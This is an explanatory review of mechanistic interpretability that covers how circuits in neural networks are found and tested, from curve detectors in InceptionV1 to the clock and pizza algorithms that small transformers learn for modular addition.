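# Circuits of interpretable features as explanations of model behaviour

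## Features, circuits and how a circuit is tested

Engineers design how a neural network is trained, but nobody writes down the steps it learns for turning an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps by examining the inside of the network. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a small part of a network's computation that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as detecting a curve in a photograph or adding two numbers. Chris Olah and colleagues gave the word this sense in 2020, in work on image classifiers. Researchers have since described circuits in toy networks, in GPT-2 small (a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 124 million parameters) and in commercial language models.

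Ideally, a circuit consists of parts that a person can name and an account of how they interact, which together explain why the network behaved as it did. Researchers disagree about how often published circuits come close to this ideal. A small computation can give much the same answers as the full network but arrive at them differently, which is why most of the tests below exist.

### How a transformer becomes a graph

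Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Each input token starts as a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table, and every layer adds to that vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as

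h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector for one token after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between token positions. The MLP is a set of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits.

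Researchers call the running sum h the residual stream. Much of the later work on circuits builds on the description of it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer "reads" from the stream through a linear projection and "writes" to it by adding a result. The stream itself does no processing, so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues also showed that the textbook presentation of a layer's heads as a single concatenated block is mathematically equivalent to separate heads that each add their own result. Within a head, one set of weights determines which position it copies from, and a separate set determines what it copies.

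Because the stream is a sum, the input to a head in layer 9 can be split into one term for the embedding, one for each earlier head and one for each earlier MLP. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each read, complicates this slightly. The network therefore forms a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) puts the number of edges at around ten thousand for GPT-2 small and a million for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, usually a very small one.

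The induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues found has only two heads. Suppose a text contains the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D". When the model processes the first "urs", a previous-token head writes into the residual stream at that position that the token before it was "D". At the second "D", an induction head uses this information to attend to "urs" and raises the logit for "urs". The second step needs the result of the first, so the circuit appears only in models with at least two attention layers. The models in that study had no MLPs, and the researchers acknowledged that they had had much less success with MLP layers.

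### Features, and what a circuit is made of

MLPs are hard to interpret because most of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the coming output that a network represents internally. A feature is usually represented as a neuron or as a direction in the network's activations (the numbers its components compute on a given input). For the token "dog", the 2024 review by Rai and colleagues lists "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as plausible features. A feature of the output might be "the next word is a capital city".

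The leading explanation for the muddled neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect superposition in the residual stream too. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries the outputs of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

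A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activation x and rewrites it as a weighted sum of fixed directions,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where the directions d come from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the strengths f are zero on any given input. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the amount of feature activity, so the autoencoder has to describe each activation with few features. A researcher, or another language model, then labels each feature by studying texts on which it is active.

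A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse dictionary to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, prefer transcoders for work on circuits because a sparse autoencoder decomposes representations, whereas a circuit is supposed to be a piece of computation. With autoencoders on both sides of an MLP, the path from one feature to the next still runs through the MLP's complicated nonlinear step. A transcoder replaces that step, so one can directly calculate the effect of one feature on another.

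Both tools leave part of the activation unexplained, and the labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were able to check their labels for simple addition by running every possible input. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from text examples alone. One feature they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Nobody can run the same check in areas such as refusals, where no full table of inputs exists.

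The meaning of "circuit" has broadened. Olah and colleagues used it for a graph whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. Many later papers use it for any subgraph of attention heads and MLPs whose edges matter by some measure. Circuits of whole components are easier to find, but a single head may do something quite different on other text, so its presence in a circuit explains little by itself. A circuit of features is easier to interpret, provided the dictionary of features represents the network accurately.

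### Removing and swapping parts

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its output while the model runs and observing the effect. For example, the model completes the prompt "The capital city of France is" with "Paris" and a partner prompt about Italy with "Rome". Ablation replaces one component's activation in the France run with another value, which can be chosen in several ways.

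Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Later layers may never have received zeros there in training, so a wrong answer may be due more to the unfamiliar input than to lost information. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many prompts. This is usually safer, but the average can also be a value that never occurs. If the activations lie on a circle, for example, their mean is at the empty centre. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the component's actual activation from another prompt, here the Italian one. However, it misses components that do the same thing on both prompts. If a head contributes "the answer is a capital city" in both runs, swapping its output changes nothing. The choice of the other prompt therefore partly determines which components end up in the circuit.

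Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. To patch in the opposite direction, the researcher starts from the Italy run, pastes in a single activation from the France run, and measures how far the output moves towards "Paris". Ablation finds components that the behaviour needs, while this restoring version finds components that are enough to bring it back. The results can differ when two heads perform the same function, because removing either one has no effect but pasting in either one restores the answer. Path patching limits the change to a single edge, so only one chosen later component receives the altered activation.

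The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". A component that raises the scores of all capital cities equally does not change this difference. The 2024 review by Rai and colleagues also recommends it over raw probability because probabilities can fail to reveal components that push against the correct answer.

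Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every edge. With a million edges and 600 example prompts, that makes 600 million runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from calculus. For each activation it multiplies the change that patching would make by the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference responds to small changes in that activation:

estimated effect ≈ (patched value − original value) × gradient

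Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt give the estimates for all components at once, which comes to 1,200 forward and 600 backward passes in the example. The estimate is inaccurate where the response is nonlinear. For instance, the gradient can be zero at the starting point even when a full-sized change would have a large effect. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) reduces this error by averaging gradients at several points between the two values, but it needs more passes.

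Automated searches use such measurements to find a circuit. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) ablates one edge of the graph at a time and discards each edge whose ablation changes the output by less than a set threshold. It still needs a run at each step, which makes it too slow for large models. Edge pruning gives every edge a mask between 0 (ablated) and 1 (kept) and trains all the masks together, so that most go to 0 while the output stays close to the original. The simplest method ranks the edges by attribution score and keeps the smallest top-ranked group that performs well enough. Each method produces a list of components and connections. Ameisen and colleagues point out that these searches identify which parts matter but don't explain what those parts do.

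### Scoring a circuit

"Well enough" usually refers to faithfulness, how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. The standard formula is

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is usually the mean logit difference over a set of test prompts, M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model has a mean logit difference of 4.0 and the fully ablated model 0.5. A circuit that reaches 3.3 has F = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. That is about where many researchers stop adding edges; Rai, Geva and Yao give 80% as the usual minimum target.

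F can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.7 scores 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2, which can happen when the ablated remainder contains components that suppress the right answer. This circuit does better on the task than the full model, so it describes the model less accurately than a circuit that scores exactly 1. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.15 scores −0.1, below the empty baseline.

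The faithfulness score F can mislead in two ways. First, m is an average, so errors on different prompts can cancel. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 2, and the circuit's are 2 and 6, then F is a perfect 1.0 although the circuit is wrong about both prompts. Second, F depends on the baseline. If another kind of ablation left the empty model at 2.0 instead of 0.5, the score of the circuit that reached 3.3 would fall from 0.8 to 0.65 without any change in the circuit's output. Joseph Miller and others, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method.

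A circuit can also be faithful even when parts of the model outside it do the same work. Researchers therefore use two further criteria. Completeness is whether the circuit contains all the parts the model uses for the behaviour. Minimality is whether every part of the circuit is needed.

If heads A and B in a model can each supply the whole effect, a circuit containing only A has F = 1. Ablating A in both the circuit and the full model reduces the circuit's effect to 0, while the model still produces the effect through B. This difference shows that the circuit is incomplete. A thorough test of completeness repeats the comparison for many different groups of components. Testing minimality also requires removing groups. In a circuit that contains both heads, removing B alone changes nothing, so B looks superfluous, but removing B does matter once A has been removed. The test for each part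 is therefore whether there is some group of other parts whose removal makes it matter. A circuit of 20 parts has over a million possible groups, so researchers check a sample. The full model is perfectly faithful and complete as a circuit of itself, but the minimality requirement rules it out.

### Starting from a task or from the units

A search for a circuit can be top-down or bottom-up. In top-down analysis, the researcher chooses a task or an algorithm and searches the network for the parts that carry it out. In bottom-up analysis, the researcher first decomposes the network into units, with few assumptions about their use, and then sees which mechanisms appear. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between identifying the roles of given components and identifying components for given roles. The 2024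 review by Rai and colleagues instead classes all of mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up, reasoning that it builds explanations from small components. That is a fair description of how the field treats components, but it leaves out the choice of task.

Rai, Geva and Yao focus on that choice. They call the usual way of finding circuits "hypothesis-driven", referring to the seldom-stated hypothesis that the model handles all the examples of a task in the same way. A researcher starts with an idea of a task and a dataset to represent it. The search scores each edge on each example, averages the scores, and returns one circuit. Averaging makes sense if the hypothesis holds, but no step checks it, and the procedure would return one circuit even if the model used two mechanisms. The hypothesis fails in some of their own experiments.

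In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued for the other approach, which was to "avoid top-down assumptions about the mechanistic hypothesis space". They reasoned that networks learn with little supervision and may develop mechanisms that nobody anticipates. Simple tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, but they thought that coming up with the right hypothesis is often harder, and expected it to get harder still as models improve. Their method draws a graph of the features that contributed to a single answer. In the successful cases, a trained person could pick out key mechanisms in under ten minutes.

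That speed requires a lot of computation beforehand. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a suitable set of transcoders would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. The evidence that the approach reveals surprising mechanisms is also weak. Lindsey and colleagues said that their case studies had turned up mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they called this a subjective answer and acknowledged that they had registered no predictions beforehand. The approach also still involves human choice, since somebody picks the prompts. Lindsey and colleagues described top-down methods as complementary to their own.

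Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the opposite complaint, that too much research explores low-level circuits without clear hypotheses. They would start from tasks with known candidate algorithms, which give sharper tests than open-ended exploration. For example, breadth-first search and depth-first search find a route through a network of rooms by visiting the rooms in different orders, so a researcher can look for traces of each in the model's attention patterns and internal states. The risk is that the candidates include only methods people already know. Sharkey and colleagues point to a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) by a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Eberle and colleagues also allow for building blocks found by observation, so the disagreement is mostly about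 where to begin.

### Location, algorithm and prediction

Papers on circuits often fail to distinguish claims that need different evidence. The most modest claim is that a circuit locates a behaviour, meaning that certain heads and connections can produce it without the rest of the network. Ablation and the faithfulness score directly test this claim. A researcher can establish it without knowing what the heads compute.

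A claim about the algorithm also specifies what each part computes and passes on. For the induction circuit, the claim would be that one head marks each position with the preceding token and another uses the marks to find what to copy. Causal scrubbing, one way to test such a claim, starts from a written hypothesis about which differences between inputs each component responds to. The researcher then replaces a component's activation with one from another input that, under the hypothesis, should be equivalent for that component. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. Eberle and colleagues borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between an algorithm and its physical implementation. The same algorithm can run on different components, and knowing either the algorithm or the components is not enough to determine the other.

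Predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs is a separate test of a circuit. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making partly as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanism to predict behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. But someone can make good predictions without knowing the mechanism. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent language model continues with "Mary", and the rule "choose the name that appears only once" predicts this without any examination of the model's internals. A high faithfulness score does not guarantee good predictions either, because researchers commonly compute it on held-out prompts that follow the same pattern as the prompts they used to find the circuit. A circuit that scores 0.9 on sentences with two names may not account for the model's answer when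 the sentence contains a third.

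## Curve detectors in an image classifier

The idea of a circuit made of readable features comes from work on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014 and that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A team at OpenAI examined thousands of its roughly 10,000 neurons, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) drew three general claims from this work. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, often to single neurons. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

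Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They compared the claims to three statements Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which biologists still accept and one of which was badly wrong. When Olah and colleagues were writing, many researchers doubted even that artificial neurons tracked anything meaningful, and some argued that image classifiers rely mostly on texture.

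Curves were a convenient test case. Nearly everyone accepted that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they detect ears or faces, so curves were a borderline case. Curves are also easy to draw artificially, and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels. The team expected to spend a week on this family of ten neurons but spent months.

### How the network builds a curve detector

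InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The activation of a neuron at position p is

a(p) = ReLU( b + Σᵢ Σ_d wᵢ(d) · aᵢ(p + d) )

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the previous layer, d runs over the cells of the grid (5 × 5 for the curve neurons), b is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When neuron i fires at offset d, it excites the later neuron if wᵢ(d) is positive and inhibits it if wᵢ(d) is negative. InceptionV1 splits this step in two, with a ReLU in between. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get a single grid, which ignores that ReLU.

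The earliest layers contain edge filters, which respond to a boundary between light and dark at a particular angle. Later layers combine these into line detectors and small, early curve detectors. The ten main curve neurons are in layer mixed3b and take most of their input from the line and early curve detectors in the previous layer. Each responds to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels in one preferred orientation.

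For the neuron that detects an arc shaped like the top of a circle, the weights from the early curve detector with the same orientation are positive along the arc and zero or slightly negative elsewhere. The neuron therefore adds up evidence for a small piece of curve at each point along a larger one. An early detector tilted slightly to one side has stronger weights on the side of the arc that it matches better. The early detector for the opposite orientation, the bottom of a circle, has negative weights along the arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the activation. Early curve detectors also fire weakly for arcs that face the opposite way, and these negative weights are a likely reason that the curve detectors in mixed3b do not.

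The neuron for the right-hand side of a circle has nearly the same weights, turned by 90 degrees, and each of its inputs is the rotated counterpart of an input to the first neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this symmetry as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W(a → b) is the grid of weights from neuron a to neuron b, and T replaces a neuron with its rotated version. The symmetry greatly shortens the explanation, because an account of one curve neuron covers the other nine with small changes. However, the four neurons in their illustration are unusually tidy. The researchers acknowledged that they had picked them for clean weights and even spacing. The curve neurons also have many smaller connections whose role the team did not understand.

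### Evidence from images

This reading of the weights depends on labels such as "early curve detector" being right. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore tested the neurons' behaviour separately, using several methods from the study of animal vision.

The first evidence came from feature visualisation, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts an image to make one neuron fire as strongly as possible. It produced curves every time, even when the algorithm was rewarded for producing varied images. This is causal evidence, since everything in the image is there because it raised the activation. But it covers only extreme activations, and a neuron might respond weakly to something quite different.

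To check one neuron's ordinary activations, Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly it had responded to them. His four categories were curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The strongest activations came reliably from curves. The neuron fired at only 11% of image positions, mostly very weakly, and he could see no curve in many of the weak cases. When the researchers weighted each case by activation strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed much of the remainder to labelling errors, because visualisations of the neuron's inputs revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. That argument is partly circular, because it uses the network's features to decide what an image contains.

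Tuning curves gave clearer results. The researchers gradually rotated photographs that excited one neuron and recorded the response of the whole family. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. The researchers also drew artificial arcs of every orientation and many radii, some of which raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changes in colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp corners had a weaker effect than arcs, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners off.

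The drawn arcs also exposed some weaknesses. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, and the ten neurons together did not cover the full range of orientations.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article from the project, describes a family of fifteen neurons that nobody had predicted. They respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team found them by going through the early layers neuron by neuron, which is a modest success for bottom-up analysis. It also answers a possible objection that researchers found curve detectors because they already knew to look for them, since biologists had found similar cells in animals.

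### Setting the weights by hand

The most demanding test was to build curve detectors from the explanation alone. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without any training. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these handmade neurons with the trained ones in InceptionV1 on drawn arcs. The two sets responded approximately alike across a range of radii and orientations. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, so the researchers could not have achieved this match by adjusting a few numbers until the output looked right.

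Ablation cannot provide this kind of evidence. Removing the line detectors could show that the curve neurons depend on lines, but not how. Even a perfectly faithful circuit still runs on the trained weights, whereas the handmade network lacks anything the explanation leaves out. Writing the program requires a sign and a size for every weight, which a vague statement such as "lines combine into curves" does not provide.

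The test does not establish that InceptionV1 uses only this algorithm. Quite different weights might produce similar responses to drawn arcs, so the argument also depends on finding the same pattern in the trained weights. The handmade detectors handled colour and texture less well than the natural ones, so the explanation was incomplete at least there.

Olah and colleagues argued that someone who understands a circuit should also be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Their example was a circuit for dog heads, in which separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads run for three layers, inhibiting each other, and then merge into neurons that respond to both. In his talk, Olah reported that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This result links a circuit to the network's answers, whereas the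 work on curves explains only why certain neurons fire. Olah and colleagues accepted that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a whole model, but they hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could combine many narrow statements into broader ones.

### The car detector

One of the circuits in *Zoom In* showed why that would be difficult. A neuron in a later layer, mixed4c, detects cars. It receives excitation from window detectors at the top of its grid, wheel detectors at the bottom and a car-body detector. This part resembles the curve circuit. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect other things, particularly dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron.

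This is the superposition described earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car raises each of ten dog neurons by 1, while a dog raises two of them by 3. A later neuron that adds up all ten receives 10 from a car and 6 from a dog, so a threshold of 8 picks out the car. Another neuron can detect the dog and ignore the car by applying a threshold of 2 to one of the two neurons that the dog raises. Olah and colleagues thought that the network saves neurons this way, and that doing so does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The earlier layer already had a clean car detector, so they could rule out that the network was unable to tell cars from dogs.

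These neurons make the network hard to understand one neuron at a time. A weight from one of them to a later neuron may carry information about dogs, cars or both, and a reader cannot tell which from the weight alone. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Looking at more neurons does not solve this, because no single neuron in that layer is the car feature. Olah also asked whether there might be "hidden features" that researchers never notice because they are always a small part of many neurons. By his count, the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

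Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls these mixed neurons a roadblock for the original project. To solve this problem, Olah and colleagues had suggested either "unfolding" a trained network into pure features or training networks that do not mix features. Sparse autoencoders take the first approach, and the features they learn can replace neurons as the nodes of a circuit.

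### Later work on the three claims

Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found curve features at several of the orientations missing from the original family. She also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. When she increased the penalty on feature activity, the double-curve feature shrank and the other two grew. These results support the claim that features are directions, but not the practice of equating them with neurons. Gorton acknowledged that the examples were selected. The double-curve feature's size also changed with the penalty, so the list of features depends partly on the autoencoder's settings.

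More recently, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) cast doubt on single directions as well. It used an autoencoder in which each feature is a small group of directions, and one group covered all curve orientations. As a drawn curve is rotated through a full circle, the activation traces a closed loop, and its position on the loop gives the orientation. On this view, the ten neurons and Gorton's additional features each capture part of one continuous quantity, and the number of "curve features" depends on how finely the tool divides the loop. This would also help to explain why the neurons' weights are rotated copies of one another. Fel and colleagues studied how the layer represents curves, not the weights that compute them, so their result changes the description of the circuit's parts more than the account of how it works.

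The claim about circuits led to most of the other research in this field, but researchers now seldom read the algorithm directly from the weights. They usually measure the effects of components instead, because attention in a transformer changes how much information moves between positions with each input, whereas the weights between two neighbouring layers of InceptionV1 are the same for every image.

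Universality had the weakest support in 2020. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several other convolutional networks, but they called this evidence "anecdotal" and had not compared the circuits behind them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the evidence to a transformer, a very different architecture that processes an image as a series of patches. The transformer's second layer contains curve features that together cover all angles. In one circuit, colour contrasts feed a line detector, lines feed a curve detector, and lines and curves feed a more complex curve detector, much the same order as in InceptionV1. But the method averages each feature over all the patches and estimates the connections from gradients, so it cannot show whether excitation follows the path of the curve, as it does in InceptionV1.

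Based on experiments with small language models, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a weaker form of universality, in which two networks trained from different random weights learn the same features, but one network's activation space must be rotated to line them up with the other's. After the rotation, the networks' activations look alike, but their weights still look different. This probably matters less for InceptionV1, where ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so gives single neurons a special status. A transformer's residual stream has no such preferred axes, so a researcher who had read a circuit from one model's weights would need to find the rotation before looking for the circuit in another model.

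## Small arithmetic networks and their rival explanations

Small networks trained on arithmetic make good test cases because a researcher can run every possible input and already knows the mathematics of the task. Work on them has produced some of the most complete descriptions of circuits in trained networks, and some of the clearest cases of rival descriptions of the same behaviour.

### Addition on a circle

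Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that the count returns to 0 after 112. The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered those pairs perfectly but did badly on the others until around 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

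The trained network places each number on a circle. Its embedding turns a number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs according to the standard identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

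The final matrices convert these values into a score for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest value a cosine can take.

The same method works on a 12-hour clock with k = 1, where each hour is 30°. To add 9 and 5, we start with their angles. 9 is at 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 is at 150° (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87 for the sum. Its angle is therefore 60°, or 2 o'clock. The score for c = 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 1. The scores for 1 and 3 are both 0.87, and the score for 8, opposite 2 on the clock, is −1.

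With 113 numbers, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the runners-up, which score 0.9985. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At k = 14, the runners-up are the answers that are off by 8. At the other four frequencies, those answers score −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and an answer off by 8 would total 1.4.

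Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights as well as in the output. The matrix that maps neuron activations to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A formula with five fitted coefficients accounts for 95% of the variance in the full table of logits, which has 113³ (about 1.4 million) entries.

The researchers ablated frequencies instead of heads or neurons. Removing any of the five from the logits substantially increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than random guessing among 113 answers (4.73). These tests show that the network depends on the five frequencies and little else. The lower loss, like a faithfulness score above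 1, means that the five frequencies do not reproduce the network's behaviour exactly, but both losses are so close to zero that the difference hardly matters here.

The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues follow the circuit's development during training, which they could not have done from accuracy alone. Throughout training, they measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies and how well without them. The circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400. The sudden improvement on new pairs came afterwards, while weight decay (a steady pressure towards smaller weights) was removing what the network had memorised. However, they could not predict when the jump would occur, and they had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies to track.

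### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether other networks learn the same algorithm. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input. Both learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm just described, which they call the clock, while the one with constant attention used a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

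The clock algorithm has to multiply a value from one input by a value from the other, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies at an angle of 210°, halfway from the centre to the edge. 1 + 1 also gives 2, but its midpoint lies on the edge at 30°. The two midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it, and the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2 is on that line too. Doubling the angle gives the same result for both sides, since 2 × 210° and 2 × 30° both end at 60°, or 2 o'clock. ReLU neurons can approximate this doubling because they can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

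The two algorithms give different logits:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 1 for 1 + 1 and 0.5 for 9 + 5. For 10 + 4 it is 0, because the two hours are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also at the centre. A network with only this circle therefore could not distinguish 10 + 4 from 11 + 5, although the first gives 2 and the second gives 4.

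Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to test the explanation. When they reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with no correct answers for certain values of a − b. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The other network's accuracy on a single circle did not depend on a − b, as the clock formula predicts.

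They also compared how well each formula fitted the logits of the constant-attention network. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the clock formula for about 75%. A researcher who tested only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a good match and attributed the rest to noise. A good fit is much stronger evidence for a formula when a plausible rival fits less well.

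To find out what determines which of the two algorithms a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention ranging from constant to ordinary. Networks with attention closer to ordinary mostly learned the clock, while those with attention closer to constant mostly learned the pizza. Wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary before they switched to the clock. Some networks may combine both algorithms, using different circles in different ways. Large language models also use more than one method when they add.

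The clock and pizza algorithms account for only part of what networks learn. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, only 34% passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others had embeddings arranged in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for future work. These results are consistent with Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network, but they are evidence against assuming that a circuit found in one trained network will be present in another with the same task and accuracy.

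*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one method. In one of the pizza networks from the earlier study, a group of neurons has frequency 15. Since 59/15 is about 3.9, a neuron in this group that responds strongly to a number also does so to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. The group therefore narrows the answer to a set of numbers roughly 4 apart, and groups with other frequencies narrow it to sets with other spacings. The right answer is the number that all these sets share. This is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, for example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The same pattern appears in a clock network.

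At that level of description, the two networks do the same thing. But the shared description does not explain why one of them fails on opposite pairs when reduced to a single circle, so predicting the effect of such an edit still requires knowing which version the network uses.

### Rival accounts of group networks

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations in which doing two in a row always amounts to a single operation in the set, and each operation has one that undoes it. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn a general version of the clock for any finite group. Their main example was the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the order of the two operations matters, unlike in addition. They trained an MLP with one hidden layer to predict the result of combining rearrangements a and b.

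In the proposed algorithm, the embedding converts each rearrangement a into a matrix ρ(a), and the matrices are such that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Mathematicians call this a representation of the group. The MLP multiplies the two matrices, and the output layer computes

score(c) = trace of ρ(abc⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the ordinary 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five objects, the trace is the number of objects that end up where they started. If c is the right answer, undoing it returns all five to their places, and the trace is 5. For any wrong answer it is at most 3. The network used a four-dimensional version of these matrices, with traces that are lower by 1, together with a simple representation that records whether a rearrangement consists of an even or odd number of swaps. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and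 the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), the clock formula again.

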